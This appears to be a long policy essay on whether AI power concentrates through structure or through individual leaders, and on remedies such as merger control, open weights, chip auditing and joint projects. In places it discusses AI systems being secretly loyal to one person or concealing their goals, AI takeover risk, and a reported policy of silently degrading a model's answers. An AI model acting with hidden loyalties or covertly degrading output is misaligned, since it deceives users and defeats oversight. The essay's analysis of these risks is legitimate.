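Mark Zuckerberg has made different choices at different times about how openly Meta releases its AI models. In February 2023 the company offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, though copies leaked within about a week. That July it let most businesses use Llama 2 for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission. A year later Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In July 2025 he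 wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

Zuckerberg had enough votes to make each decision alone, so a change of leader can't explain the shifts. The models had become more capable and more expensive, and Meta had fallen behind the leading developers. He may have become more worried about safety, but a company with an expensive model to protect would have had a reason to say so even if he hadn't.

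These decisions complicate the hypothesis that leaders affect how power is used more than whether it concentrates. The hypothesis fits OpenAI and Anthropic well, since very different people led them to the frontier and then used that position differently. But a leader who publishes a strong model reduces concentration by making it easier for others to enter the market. One leader's effect is limited, because others may publish models too. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released models that rival or surpass Llama, so open-weight models would have remained available even if Meta had stopped releasing them.

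### Choices that became constraints

All these comparisons may start too late. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg were responding to pressures that a few people had helped create years earlier, so anyone judging from events in 2023 or 2026 could mistake the effects of individual decisions for the effects of structure.

OpenAI's bet on scale is the main example. In January 2020 it published research by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others on scaling laws for language models. A few months later it announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Investors became willing to pay for larger models, and the cost of competing rose.

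Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei helped found Anthropic. They disagreed with OpenAI about safety but kept its strategy of scaling up models. Anthropic is therefore a weaker test than it seems of whether different leaders would have changed the outcome, because its founders had helped create the expensive competition they later faced.

The market pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 were also partly the result of earlier decisions by OpenAI's own leaders. In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm so that they could raise capital and reward employees with a share of future profits. OpenAI's statement on Altman's dismissal described that restructuring as preserving the non-profit's oversight. Within days of the dismissal, the investors and employees brought in by the restructuring made that oversight unworkable.

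A simple model shows how early choices can matter more than later ones. Put one red and one blue ball in an urn, draw one at random, and return it with another ball of the same colour. Repeat this many times. If the urn holds N balls, drawing red instead of blue changes the expected final share of red by

1 ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same color. Drawing red rather than black changes the resulting share of red balls by one-third on the first draw, but by only about 1 percentage point on the 99th. The economist W. Brian Arthur used urns like this to explain how a technology can win because of small early advantages. If talent and money flow to AI developers in a similar way, the people who made the first few decisions had far more influence than their successors, even though the rules stayed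 the same.

How much this supports the individual explanation depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. Researchers had been increasing the compute in leading models for years before GPT-3, and Google had the transformer and the data centres. Google's DeepMind announced a larger language model, Gopher, in December 2021, about 18 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. But DeepMind had seen GPT-3 by then, so Gopher shows how quickly a rich company could follow OpenAI, but not how soon it would have built such a model without OpenAI's example.

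Even with different leaders at OpenAI, someone would very probably have discovered that training larger models on more data and compute improves them, because scaling laws describe a fact about the technology. The high fixed costs would have followed. OpenAI's leaders brought this forward, perhaps by a few years, and influenced which companies benefited. A few years could matter a great deal if governments would have used them to prepare, but governments' record since then gives little reason to assume they would have.

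The hypothesis therefore holds better for a mature industry than for a young one. Once several companies are spending billions of dollars, replacing one company's chief executive changes what that company does with its power but has little effect on how many companies compete. Before that, a small group's decision to take a technical idea seriously can affect the timing of the competition.

### Cases that could narrow the question

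Nvidia may provide the next good case, because its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive when Huang left. If Nvidia keeps its share of the AI chip market under new leadership, that would support the structural explanation. But chip designers plan products years ahead, so the first few years will mostly reflect Huang's decisions.

Former OpenAI leaders have also started companies with different plans. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence began in 2024, saying it would build no product before superintelligence. If it reached the frontier without selling anything, that would be strong evidence that leaders can avoid the commercial path that OpenAI and Anthropic took. Failure would be weaker evidence of the opposite, because most start-ups fail whatever their plan.

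If Zuckerberg left Meta or Musk left SpaceX unexpectedly, for instance through illness, that would be the closest parallel to the cases in studies of leaders who died in office. Both men have voting control of their companies, so a successor would face the same market with different preferences and perhaps without the same control. Observers could record predictions about spending, open weights and safety before the successor made any decisions.

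The early period needs different evidence. Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public before ChatGPT appeared. Internal records from 2020 to 2022 could show whether Google's executives were already planning to spend at OpenAI's rate or changed their plans only after seeing what OpenAI had done.

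## Whether extreme concentration would be seized or would come about by drift

The structural and individual explanations also lead to different forecasts of how extreme concentration would happen. Stead and Hobbs use that term for a small group disempowering most people in a way nobody can reverse. If leaders' characters matter most, it would probably begin with someone who wanted it, and the risk would depend on who runs the leading developers and governments. If costs and competition matter most, it could happen under well-meaning leaders, and replacing them would change little.

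### Taking power with fewer helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how someone could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Such AI was well beyond the systems of the time. The paper starts from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse.

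AI could weaken this check if an institution replaced its staff with systems that obey its leader. Commercial or military competition could drive the replacement, and the leader might decide only later to use it to seize power. Forethought imagines a developer that replaces its senior engineers with AI willing to follow any legal instruction, because managers argue that stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity. It also imagines an army that buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

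An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone, and if it helped to build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable systems for themselves, citing security or productivity, and get better strategic advice than anyone who might oppose them.

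Seizing power is easier when it requires fewer people's help. Suppose a leader needs 50 officials and officers, each of whom would agree with probability 0.9 whatever the others did. The chance that all 50 agree is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI does most of their work and the leader needs only five people, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real people watch each other before deciding, so these numbers are only an illustration. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because other forces stayed out of it.

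OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Employees could also use that threat to stop a leader, but they would lose this leverage if AI systems did their jobs.

AI could make a leader's character matter more. Jones and Olken found that autocrats affected economic growth most where no party or legislature could oppose them, and a leader with an AI workforce that can't refuse orders would face even fewer constraints. Forethought, however, suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. In that case, leaders' earlier conduct would be a poor guide to whether they would seize power, and safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties might do more good than choosing leaders carefully.

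### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more tasks, companies that keep human workers lose out to those that replace them, and governments face similar pressure. AI companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for the state to protect people's economic position.

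Suppose, for example, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A policy that makes workers 10% less productive then costs it 8% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies grow until work supplies only 10%, the same policy costs it 1%. The government may still care about its citizens, but it has much less financial reason to look after them.

Hadshar (2025) develops this argument in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide to the problem for people choosing careers, published in April and updated in December. She points out that large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has had to persuade many people that the work was acceptable, or at least worth doing for the wages.

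In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a future in which Americans still vote and the candidate who offers the most attractive handouts wins. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes, and voters accept this because they are getting richer.

In Hadshar's version, a few people keep control of the AI systems and gain the power that everyone else loses. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, mainly warns that humanity as a whole could lose influence, which could eventually include the owners. A company that must let AI make its decisions to keep up with competitors may end up with an owner who holds every vote but has little real choice.

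The likelihood of drift depends on whether people can keep political power after they lose economic importance. Von Knebel argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) that modern democracy rests on an unusual set of conditions that may not last. Still, retired people do little paid work, and politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one when oil became a major source of public money. But Norway still needs its people to work, so nobody knows whether a democracy could survive if almost all of its income came from machines.

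*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post, argues that drift requires less to go wrong than a takeover by AI. For drift to happen, AI has to make the people who control it more productive, their advantage has to compound, and political institutions have to respond too slowly. The post says the first two are already happening, but evidence for the second is mixed. Revenue has grown very quickly at the leading developers, but their leads over one another have shrunk. Political institutions haven't clearly failed, since Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws despite the industry's lobbying.

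### Where researchers disagree

Hadshar's profile includes a third process, which she calls epistemic interference. In this process, people lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests, perhaps because events move too fast or someone deliberately misleads them. She reports that the experts she consulted disagree about whether power grabs, economic forces or epistemic interference matter most. In a forum post about the profile, *New 80k problem profile*, she describes another disagreement, about whether to worry more about the head of an AI company or a head of state.

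She herself thinks the processes would reinforce each other, and her fictional example is hard to classify as either seizure or drift. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. By 2035 Apex's systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter the information its members see. The systems have been quietly furthering Apex's interests, though nobody has staged a coup.

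Hadshar also considers ways that power could stay spread out. AI might never improve itself quickly, or the improvement might stall, so that followers catch up. Competition might give ordinary customers access to very capable models. Much also depends on timing, which experts can't predict well. In one survey, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but they gave the same chance for all human occupations only by 2116. The questions are similar enough that a 69-year difference is a reason to distrust both answers.

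Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people studying this, and according to a LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration*, Forethought does much of the research. Forethought researchers produced both the coup report and the 80,000 Hours profile, so agreement between the two documents on the main mechanisms is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

### Putting numbers on the routes

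*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

These numbers are one author's judgments. Some come straight from intuition and others from a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive guesses, though about narrower questions. Nonplus gives wide ranges around the results.

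If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions held, these routes would contribute only 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, there would be a roughly even chance of AI systems taking over. If they did, no group of 25 people would be in control, so that outcome wouldn't count towards the 23%.

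Most of the 23% involves a head of government. According to nonplus, the likeliest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led only by a company head total about 8%, roughly a third of the 23%. An autocrat whose country won the race wouldn't need to seize power at home, so this route fits neither explanation neatly. Which country wins might depend on chips, money and researchers, but what happened next would depend on the ruler's character.

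The low figure for company leaders rests mainly on Nonplus's claim that a company leader would first have to overcome the national government, which could notice the threat and step in. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a company leader gets into a position to take control and tries. The risk is then 8% if the government fails to stop that leader 40% of the time, 14% if it fails 70% of the time, and 2% if it fails 10% of the time.

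### Whether a government could stop a company

A government might not see the danger in time. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top developers have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years, but argues that the same gap could matter far more once AI speeds up AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed. The leader might keep its best systems internal, as Anthropic did with Mythos for about four months in 2026, so officials might not know how far ahead it was.

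The government might also come to depend on the company it needed to restrain. Cotra expects police forces and armies to need AI to defend against other AI. If one company's systems were much better than its rivals', the government would have to rely on them even to defend itself against that company.

SpaceX may be an early example of this dependence. In *Nationalize SpaceX*, Galloway (2026) says Musk controls two-thirds of the active satellites orbiting Earth. Galloway also cites a Washington Post report that Iran used SpaceX's Starlink service against American troops, which SpaceX denies. But Galloway proposes that the government take over the company, which assumes it still could.

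Nvidia's experience is a more direct reason to remain undecided. The board reinstated Jensen Huang in November, within weeks of his resignation, so we can no longer observe how the company does without him. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Trump, who had intervened, told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do." Trump had reason to exaggerate his part, and the fall in Nvidia's share price had already put pressure on the directors. Still, a president can put great pressure on a chip company through export licences and defence contracts.

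However, Trump used that influence to restore a founder whom the board could have kept out, not to limit anyone's power. This is closer to the alliance between a head of government and a company that nonplus describes than to a government restraining a company. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot, the state also pressured a developer, for wanting limits on how the military used its models. Anthropic lost business as a result but didn't give in.

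If governments can easily control AI companies, the risk from company leaders falls but the risk from heads of government may rise. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei told CBS that a single government "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company could". He has an interest in saying so because he heads a company, but the same worry applies to proposals to merge AI projects under governments.

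A slower example is the East India Company, a British trading company that raised an army, waged wars and collected taxes. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* compares SpaceX to it. The company gained control of Bengal in 1757. Parliament first regulated it seriously in 1773, when the company needed a loan, and put its political decisions under a government board in 1784. The Crown didn't take over its territories until 1858, after a major rebellion.

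The British state could have acted against the East India Company much sooner, because the company operated under a Crown charter that had to be renewed. But its trade was valuable, many members of Parliament owned its shares, and it knew far more about India than ministers did. A government may therefore have the means to stop a company and still wait for decades, whereas with AI it might have only months to act.

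The comparison also supports nonplus in one respect, because the company conquered states in India but never overpowered Britain. Countries without a frontier developer may similarly have more to fear from a foreign company than that company's own government does. When the Crown finally took over, it did not give power to the people the company had ruled.

### What would change the estimates

The most useful evidence about company leaders would be how far ahead the leading developer is once AI does most AI research. If one developer pulled steadily away from the others, nonplus's 8% would look too low. So far the lead on Epoch's index has kept passing between developers, which suggests that none is pulling away, but people still set the direction of most research, so this pattern may not last once AI does most of it.

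The terms of military contracts would also be evidence of how likely a seizure is. A government that buys AI from several suppliers and requires it to put the law above any individual's orders would be harder for a president or a company to capture. If independent auditors regularly found hidden loyalties that other researchers had planted in AI systems, a secret seizure would look less likely, though a company with much better AI than its auditors might still fool them.

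Evidence of drift would appear in different places, such as workers' share of national income, AI companies' share of tax revenue, and whether elections still change policy when voters and those companies disagree. Voters' concern about AI in the November 2026 elections still gives politicians a reason to listen to them. It would be more worrying if voters kept electing critics of the industry and policy stayed the same.

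Comparing developers could help separate the two explanations. Musk, Altman and Amodei have different temperaments and face different checks. If their companies replace staff and hand decisions to AI at about the same rate, competition is probably responsible. If one leader moves much faster than the others, keeps the best systems for a small circle and resists outside inspection, that leader's character deserves more of the blame.

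## What governments can do about markets and races

If costs and competition concentrate power, governments have to change the terms on which companies compete. Different causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, letting more companies reach the frontier also adds competitors to the race.

### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control is meant to stop companies from buying up independent challengers. Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to have stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a start-up's trade secrets long before a court separates the two companies. Hiring a start-up's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection, is even harder to reverse, since no court can order researchers back to their old jobs. Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine that deal. They withdrew their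 requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission couldn't take such cases from countries with no power to review the deals themselves.

The standard of proof matters as much as the timing. Most start-ups would never have become serious rivals, so an authority that must show harm is likely will clear almost every purchase. Suppose that a start-up has a 10% chance of becoming a rival worth $50 billion to customers, and that blocking its sale would prevent $2 billion in savings. Allowing the sale costs customers 0.1 × $50 billion, or $5 billion, on average, so the authority should block it even though the harm probably won't happen. The economist Jason Furman's 2019 review for the British government recommended weighing mergers this way.

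Stricter merger control could also leave fewer challengers. Many investors back start-ups hoping to sell them to larger companies, and they will invest less if authorities are likely to block the sales. Korinek and Vipra's proposal to scrutinise exclusive contracts carries less of this risk because it leaves investments in place. Korinek and Vipra also worry about early access to models, such as when OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. Such access matters more as businesses come to depend on the newest model.

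### Equal access to chips and cloud

To stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, governments could forbid them from developing any, make them run the two businesses separately, or require them to treat all developers alike. Korinek and Vipra favour considering the last option. American federal rules have applied it to electricity since 1996, requiring utilities that own power lines to carry rivals' electricity on the same terms as their own. Britain went further with telephone lines. In 2006, BT moved its local network into a separate division, Openreach, which had to serve BT's competitors equally.

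Requiring a cloud company to charge every developer the same price would not put its rivals on equal terms. Suppose the company spends $2 to supply an hour of chip time and charges every developer $10, including its own AI division. The division's extra $8 stays inside the company, so an hour costs the company as a whole $2 but costs a rival $10. To remove this advantage, a regulator would have to limit the price or require the cloud business and the AI division to have separate owners. Limiting the price makes new data centres less profitable, which is a serious drawback when chips are scarce. Separating the owners gives up the savings from vertical integration.

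Also, utility law forbids only undue discrimination between similar customers. A start-up that rents 100 chips for a week isn't similar to Anthropic, so it could still have to pay more and wait longer. The rule would most benefit the large independent developers, which need the least help.

Chip designers raise a different problem, because Nvidia mostly doesn't compete with its customers. Congress considered making chip companies serve American buyers before those in China and other restricted countries, but dropped the idea from the annual defence bill in December 2025. The rule would not have stopped the largest American buyers from taking most of the supply.

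### What industrial policy can reach

Competition law is weakest where the supply chain is most concentrated. As Akimitsu points out, merger review can shape the model and cloud markets, but it can't create a second maker of advanced lithography machines or break up refining in another country. Governments have to build alternatives in those parts of the chain, and Akimitsu works out how far they could do this for minerals.

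A government's options depend on whether geology or past investment caused the concentration. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite, and it has 1.3% of cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt. Other countries could build refineries, but private companies hesitate to build them when an established rival can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium became available.

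A government can remove that risk by guaranteeing a minimum price. For gallium this would be cheap, because the world produces only about 909,000 kilograms a year. If governments paid $300 a kilogram above the market price for a tenth of that amount, they would spend about $27 million a year extra. They wouldn't need new mines, because Western plants already refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium it contains.

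Other materials, such as tungsten and processed rare earths, have poor substitutes, so Akimitsu sees no quick way around a cut in supplies and recommends stockpiles. The Democratic Republic of the Congo holds half of the world's cobalt reserves, so more mining elsewhere can help only to a limited extent. These calculations don't apply to lithography, where the obstacle is decades of engineering knowledge at one Dutch company.

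Industrial policy of this kind protects the AI industry from a foreign government but does little to increase the number of developers. Secure chip supplies help the leading developers at least as much as anyone else.

### Switching suppliers and the Digital Markets Act

A supplier has less power over customers who can easily leave, even when there are few suppliers. Leaving a cloud provider is hard because customers adapt their data, security processes and staff skills to one company's system, as Marciniak (2026) explains in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Competing models may also run on the same cloud, so a customer who switches models can still depend on the same cloud provider.

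Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for the interfaces through which software calls a model, and services that offer many companies' models for one flat fee. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a "router" that sends each question to the model that suits it best, using independent "judge" models to assess quality. A small company with an excellent legal model could then receive legal questions without building a general chatbot. Most of the team works at Martian, a model-routing company. A popular router could itself become a gatekeeper, since it would decide which models got customers.

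The EU has gone furthest in making these ideas law. Its Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch providers since September 2025, and from 12 January 2027 it bans them from charging for switching. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), in force since November 2022, puts stricter duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. A gatekeeper must let some rival services work with its own, and it can't combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. The consent rule matters for AI because it makes it harder for a company to use data from its social network or search engine to gain an advantage in another market.

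The DMA covers search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but doesn't list AI models as a separate category. It presumes a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, its service had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU in each of the last three years. Korinek and Vipra doubt this is fast enough for AI. A chatbot that first passed 45 million users in 2024 would meet the test only at the end of 2026, by which time the lead in capability had changed hands many times. But the Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper after a market investigation, so the rule is less rigid than they suggest.

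In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), although they didn't meet the usual thresholds. It aimed to finish in about 12 months. It also opened a third investigation into whether the DMA's duties, which lawmakers wrote mainly with consumer platforms in mind, suit cloud computing. In January 2026 it began separate proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data. So by late 2026 the DMA affected AI most clearly through products that gatekeepers already controlled, and it did not yet apply to frontier developers in general.

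These rules have drawbacks. Sharing users' data helps smaller companies but conflicts with privacy law, which restricts such transfers. Strict requirements can also delay products. Korinek and Vipra note that Google and Anthropic released products late in Europe, and they warn of an "intelligence divide" between Europe and countries with better models.

### Public compute and a research commons

Governments can also buy compute and give researchers access to it. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and the EU plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a cluster for GPT-4's generation needed about 10,000 chips of similar power, and one for the next generation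 about 100,000. Even if Isambard-AI were used for nothing else, it would have about half the chips needed for GPT-4's generation and a twentieth of those needed for the next.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argues for a much larger measure, a research commons with frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, public and philanthropic money, and staff from both universities and industry. His example of the risk is a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to the company's assumption that it had the right to decide.

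He takes the risk of AI-assisted weapons seriously, but thinks openness helps with safety because more people can find mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. The analogy works better for accidents, such as those caused by aircraft faults, than for misuse, because an outsider who finds a way to get weapons advice from a model may use it.

Konwinski concedes that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, but hopes this will push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook. Even if they never trained a leading model, they could check companies' claims about their own models. Marciniak makes this case for universities, which now often rely on cloud credits from the companies they would need to criticise. Public compute is therefore a better remedy for secrecy than for high costs. It would also require buying many chips, probably from Nvidia.

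### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies compete with its developer without paying to train a model of their own. In an August 2026 letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a group of companies asked American policymakers not to restrict the practice. News Anyway reports that 32 companies and organisations had signed by the first Friday evening, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Cisco and DoorDash. Google signed the next day. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter.

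Anthropic has long argued that more capable models need stronger safeguards, which probably explains why it didn't sign. It also earns its money from closed models, so it would lose customers to free copies of similar ones. Most of the signers had opposing interests. Nvidia sells chips no matter who trains the model, and DoorDash buys AI and wants it cheap. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since it keeps its best models closed, but the letter contained no request for it to publish them.

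The immediate cause was Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 27 July. Some American officials wanted to restrict access to Chinese models, which would have removed a great deal of competition. According to Akimitsu's figures, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Epoch's sample for 2025. The letter also asked policymakers not to confuse distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) with unlawful copying. Followers use distillation to catch up cheaply, so a broad ban on it would protect the leaders.

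Open weights also protect customers after they have chosen a supplier. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, changes the terms or goes bankrupt. This permanence is also the main safety objection to open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published, and users can remove the safeguards. Korinek and Vipra accept that publication would no longer be an option if a model posed severe risks, however useful it was for competition.

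Most countries restrict access to explosives and dangerous pathogens without much regret, so Altman was too sweeping when he defended openness on a podcast by saying that trading liberty for safety had always been "a long-term net loss". A more practical objection is that restrictions on American models do little if Chinese developers publish equally capable ones a few months later. An effective limit would need China's agreement, or a way to keep American users from downloading files that are already public.

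Publishing a model's weights does not give more people the compute to run it, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, so just loading the model requires 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Publishing weights may even strengthen the cloud companies' position, because customers pay them to run whichever model they pick.

### What rivals may agree

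The remedies so far mostly address markets. Addressing a race requires rivals to agree on something, which is the opposite of what ordinary competition policy encourages. Competition law lets each company pause on its own, but agreements between competitors to produce less are highly suspect. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models looks a lot like one.

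A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. American engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not overrule that decision. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. That agreement slowed a safety improvement, so it was much worse than an AI pause, but the case shows that the law protects competition in technical development as well as in prices.

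Companies can still usually share research on hazards, report incidents to each other and write common testing standards, provided they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or launch dates. American companies can also lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all, as the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" in effect did. EU law allows restrictive agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. In 2000 the Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling the least energy-efficient models.

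Anthropic asked American regulators in 2023 to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law permits. Guidance would help companies cooperate on testing, but a joint delay would probably need an exemption. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies.

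An antitrust exemption could easily lead to a cartel. If the leading developers may decide together when a model is safe enough to sell, they can also delay a newcomer or keep an old product profitable for longer. A narrow exemption could cover only training and release dates above a stated capability level, expire after a year or two, and require public records. A law that makes every frontier developer wait, as Amodei has proposed, avoids much of the problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

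### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Any limit on the pace of AI depends on catching cheats quickly. Belfield, a governance researcher at Cambridge, describes several methods that rely on the size of training runs. Companies would notify the government before a large run, data centres would report how customers use their chips, and inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

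One of these methods sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips that should be idle. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be working on a secret training run. If a share q of the chips is secretly busy and the auditor tests n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of a data centre's chips are busy, an auditor who tests 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one busy chip. If only 1% are busy, the auditor needs to test about 300, which is still very few in a data centre with 100,000 chips. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects trade secrets.

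The method can't find chips that the auditor doesn't know about, so Belfield also proposes a registry of advanced chips. Internationally, he would pair it with an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty under which only countries with certified rules could import the best chips. Countries would accept inspection in return for chips, and they would have some reason to agree because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that each step in AI chip production often has only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for the goods that nuclear exporters control.

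The scheme assumes that leading models need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield says it would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced that need, as they partly have for the Chinese developers. Chip controls could still slow the leading developer, but they would do less to slow its followers. China would also have to accept a system in which the United States and its allies controlled the chip supply. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, as nuclear ones did.

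### One project or several

Belfield's most ambitious proposal would merge most of the competing developers rather than only slow the race between them. The United States and its allies would fund a public-private partnership to train frontier models. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs, though he admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

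The partnership would start with a pilot and buy each new generation of chips in advance. If the pilot went well, the largest private and national projects would join. No law would ban developers outside the partnership from training their own models, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, so everyone else would always be a generation behind. Belfield concedes that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but argues that rising costs are concentrating it anyway.

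He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and they leave out what might be the most serious alternative, several regulated companies under a shared limit on how fast they can develop AI.

The argument that the allied project would be safe from misuse depends on its partners. Belfield thinks secret or reckless decisions are less likely when several governments and companies must keep supporting the project. But he also expects the American government to make the final decisions and only notify or consult the others. A partner who objected could leave, but would then lose access to the best chips and models. The threat to leave would weaken as the project's lead grew.

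Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* reaches the opposite conclusion, though with a great deal of doubt. Its best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because of the danger of concentrated power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project with regulated private companies and finds the same trade-off. An international project would be more likely to have a monopoly, which could leave more time to deal with misaligned AI but could also lead to abuse of power and less innovation. It would be more feasible than a United Nations project and need fewer concessions to authoritarian states.

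Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would spread the gains from AI without nationalising the companies that develop it. They would operate within a government framework, and investors around the world could own shares in them. The model works with one leading company or several, and is close to what exists now. Wider ownership would spread the profits, but Anthropic and SpaceX show that a company can sell shares to the public without sharing control.

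A single project could also be limited to training the base model. The law would bar it from selling services, lobbying or using the model for anything else, and many private companies would adapt and sell the model. This would end the race to train models and keep competition among products, provided that somebody could enforce the limits on an organisation with the most capable AI in the world.

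The remedies pull in different directions when one looks at both aims together.

| Remedy | Effect on concentration | Effect on racing and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive cloud deals | Makes existing developers more independent | Little direct effect |
| Equal access to cloud | Makes entry easier | Adds companies to the race |
| Easier switching | Weakens the leaders' hold on customers | Makes a pause more expensive |
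| Public compute for testing models | Reduces dependence on companies' own claims | Helps outsiders find dangers |
| Open weights | Spreads models, but not compute | Helps research, but nobody can undo a release |
| Mandatory delay for all frontier developers | Leaves the number of developers about the same | Slows the domestic race |
| Single joint project | Leaves one main developer | Ends the domestic race, but not the one with other countries |

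Common standards that make it easier for customers to switch developers put pressure on a monopolist, but they also mean that a careful company loses more customers if it pauses while its rivals continue. Suppose a developer pauses for six weeks and loses 2% of its remaining customers each week because rivals have newer models. It keeps about 89% of them. If common standards raise the weekly loss to 6%, it keeps only 69%.

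Public testing and a mandatory delay avoid most of the conflict because neither requires fewer developers. They may not be enough if a single stolen model could cause a disaster, because each additional developer gives thieves another target. Belfield noted that no AI company in 2024 had security that would reliably stop organised criminals, let alone a hostile state. One heavily guarded site would be easier to defend than four, but it would also be worth more to anyone who broke in.

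Governments can put off choosing between one project and several. Belfield's pilot would add a developer, and the number would fall only when governments merged the private projects into it. By then they would know whether the partnership could train a good model, keep it secure and accept oversight. They could still stop before the merger, but afterwards no independent Western developer of the same size would be left to take over if the project went wrong.

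## What can be done about the power of individual leaders

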